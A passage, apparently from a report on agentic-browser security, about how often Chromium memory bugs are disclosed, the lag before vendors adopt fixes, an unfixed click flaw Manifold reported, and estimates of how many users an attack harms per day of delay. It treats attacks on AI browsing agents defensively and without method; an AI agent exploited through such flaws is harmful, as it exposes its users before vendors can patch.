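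Browsers need such fixes often. Lee and colleagues report that researchers disclosed an average of about six memory-corruption bugs in Chrome each month from 2023 to 2025. Chrome updates automatically, but other companies that build agentic browsers on Chromium must adopt each fix before it reaches their users. Meanwhile, attackers can study the published fix to learn what the bug was.

The time between a report and a fix varies greatly. The click flaw Manifold reported was still present 47 days later, and Anthropic's target for retiring Dispatch came about five and a half months after Weizman's report. If an attack harms an average of one user an hour, it would harm about 48 people before a vendor that takes two days fixes the flaw, and about 1,128 if the vendor takes 47 days. Faster detection and repair would spare more than a thousand people, but not those whose agents encountered the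 attack before anyone knew about it.
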